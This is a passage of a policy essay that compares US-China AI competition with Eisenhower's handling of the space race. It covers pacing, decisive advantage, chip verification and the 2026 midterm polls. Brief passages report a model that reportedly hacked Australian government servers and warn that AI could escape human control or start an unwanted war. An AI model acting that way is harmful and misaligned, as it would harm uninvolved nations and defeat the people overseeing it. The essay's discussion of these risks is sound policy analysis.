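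Artificial intelligence also has direct military uses. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies. Chinese military researchers worry that American AI could help locate and strike China's nuclear weapons. Albert Wohlstetter and the Gaither panel had a similar worry about American bombers in the 1950s. Eisenhower would have grouped this kind of AI with missiles and reconnaissance satellites, which he did not neglect.

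Many who reject pacing think that far more is at stake. In *Is America Winning The AI Race?*, for the *Epoch Times*, Svab (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". Most of the ten defence and cybersecurity experts Svab consulted thought the situation serious but less apocalyptic. Dmitri Alperovitch, who runs a policy institute, told a hearing that whoever had the best models and infrastructure would probably win "the 21st century", according to the *Washington Examiner*'s *The US-China AI war heats up*.

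The theory behind such statements is that the leader in AI could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for an advantage big enough to allow "complete world domination". An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes two ways of getting one. A very capable system might cripple an enemy's military command through cyberattacks, or it might keep improving itself until its owner's scientific lead was too great to overcome. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* explains that for people who accept this theory, nothing matters as much as moving faster than China. If they are right, a lead of a few months could be decisive, and the Moon race is a useless guide to competition in AI.

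The first article in The Cipher Brief replies that AI advances continuously, with "no single threshold that confers decisive, let alone permanent advantage", and that competitors copy each other's advances. The second calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. The record so far supports these critics. Chinese companies have stayed only months behind American ones, which they could not have done if each advance had put the leader out of reach. But people did most of the research during that period, so the record cannot rule out a runaway lead once machines do it.

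Some writers reject the idea of a race altogether. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that the competition with China "isn't a race and isn't worth running". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the claim that China would win if the United States slowed down "complete BS". Rejecting the idea altogether goes too far if AI can threaten a nuclear deterrent, because a country could then have good military reasons to keep up, though it would not necessarily need every new model a few months sooner.

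### Companies in place of a government programme

Eisenhower could slow NASA by asking Congress for less money. American AI companies raise their own money, so a president who wanted to slow them would need a new law, control over their supply of chips or an agreement among competitors. He would also lack Eisenhower's favourite argument, the balanced budget, because private investors bear most of the cost of a new AI model. AI development still burdens the public in other ways, including through the effects of large data centres on the surrounding areas.

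Companies on both sides of the argument have interests of their own. Thomas Lanphier, who warned Senator Symington about hidden Soviet missile tests, worked for the manufacturer of the Atlas missile. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* calls the supposed Chinese threat a "performative manipulation" by technology executives and White House officials. Commercial interest was not the only motive, however. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's October 2022 limits on chip exports to China partly to Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford. The companies that want pacing may also be serving themselves, since rules that slow everyone could help those already in front. We cannot judge from anyone's motives whether China would catch up, just as Lanphier's job did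 not make him wrong about the missile gap; his figures were wrong.

### Danger from the technology itself

An AI system might harm the country that built it or uninvolved countries, whereas a failed satellite usually did no harm to the country that launched it. The Straits Times opinion column *US v China* (2026) notes that on the second day of Xi's visit to Washington, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. The columnist worries that a system acting on its own, or in the wrong hands, could start a war that neither government wanted.

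The risk of losing control of AI is the strongest reason for pacing its development, but Eisenhower had no reason to fear that an American satellite would turn on the United States. Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, yet he wants democracies to hold the most powerful systems. If nobody can control such a system, it hardly matters which country built it. Amodei could answer that a careful leader has a better chance of learning to control one than a government that nobody can question. But the leader must use its advantage to be careful, and fear of losing that advantage makes this harder.

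The same danger gives the U.S. and Chinese governments a reason to cooperate. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, points out that a model that helps terrorists is dangerous whether it comes from San Francisco or Hangzhou. He thinks a comprehensive treaty is too ambitious because the governments do not yet agree on which risks are most serious, but he thinks they can cooperate without trusting each other.

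However, an American slowdown could not make Chinese models safe. The *Foreign Policy* article notes that American companies can shut off models that run on their own servers, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June to comply with export rules. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. The Chinese company Zhipu delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because it worried about what the model could do in cyberattacks. Within days of publication, somebody posted a version without the safety restrictions.

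The Stanford panel raised a related concern, that a model can be dangerous even if it is six to nine months behind the best. ChinaTalk's argument offers some reassurance, because if Chinese companies depend on American advances, they will develop dangerous models later when those advances slow.

### What could do the work of Corona?

Satellites could settle the missile argument because a launch site is large, stays where it is and takes more than a year to build. Some of the things AI depends on are also large and hard to hide. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, analysts estimate that China has computing power equal to about a million of Nvidia's H100 chips, against more than 30 million in the United States. Chinese companies may be able to rent almost a million more in South-East Asia. One of the analysts, Aqib Zakaria, warns that "everyone's numbers are hazy".

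The machines that make the chips are easier to count. China imported about 90 immersion lithography systems, which print circuits onto silicon, in each of 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of the Dutch company ASML's exports of these systems. If imports continue at this rate, China could approach or reach American capacity for making AI chips within a decade, so counting the machines would give several years' warning.

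Counting machines and chips is a little like measuring the floor space of a missile factory, since both show only how much a country could do. A photograph of a data centre cannot show whether its chips are training a dangerous new model or answering customers' questions.

Testing the models themselves gives better evidence, and Americans can examine their rival's technology more easily now than in 1957. Many leading Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to examine, while the leading American companies keep their models' weights secret. Chinese officials therefore have more reason than American officials to worry about hidden capabilities, including any that might help find their missiles.

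An agreement to slow down would need still better evidence, because each side would have to know that the other was not secretly training a forbidden model. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) draws warnings from nuclear arms control, beginning with the talks of early 1963 on banning all nuclear tests. By then the American and Soviet positions differed only on the number of inspections allowed each year. The two governments never agreed on that number, and that summer they settled for a treaty that still permitted underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

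Inspectors in a data centre might also learn its owner's secrets. Svab cites unnamed insiders who say Beijing suspects that American safety proposals are a way of finding out what Chinese AI can do. This is thin evidence, but the suspicion would be natural, and Eisenhower's officials had a similar worry about letting inspectors examine satellites.

Better evidence might not lead to restraint. Satellite photographs disproved the missile gap in 1961, and Kennedy still went ahead with a large build-up. In AI, the public already has a reasonable measure of the gap, but it has not settled the argument. Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", while Vagle and ChinaTalk see room to slow down. Sacks disagrees with them mainly about how much a month matters, which satellites and tests can't measure.

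### Voters in 2026

Americans were wary of AI in 2026, but the best-known polls did not include a question on whether the country should slow its development. Common Dreams collects several of them in its article on the race with China. Pew found in March that 50 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Gallup found in the spring that 71 per cent opposed data centres in their area. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, three in four thought AI companies were not doing enough to keep their products from causing serious harm. A respondent could give all these answers and still want the United States to stay ahead of China.

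*AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that opponents of data-centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Cato Institute, 2026) adds that 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio. The measures ranged from outright bans to zoning rules, so they were hardly a national vote on AI.

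Democrats won control of Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres with helping them in key races, and notes that groups favouring faster AI development spent heavily with little success. Pollsters seem to disagree about how much the issue mattered. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, told *Newsweek* that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent. In CBS News' exit poll, more than half of voters called data centres a major factor (*Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

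Both findings can be true, because a voter may call several issues major but name only one as the most important. The issue may also have changed few votes, since the exit poll found that most Republicans opposed a data centre near their homes and most of them voted Republican anyway. Similarly, many Americans under Eisenhower thought their country was behind in space but still approved of him.

A president who supported pacing in 2026 would probably have met less public resistance than Washington's talk of a race suggests. He would have faced a greater political risk if a Chinese model had then taken the lead, because his opponents could have blamed him. None of these polls measured how voters would react to that. Trump, like Eisenhower in his second term, cannot run for president again, and he has used that freedom to resist the regulation many voters seem to want.
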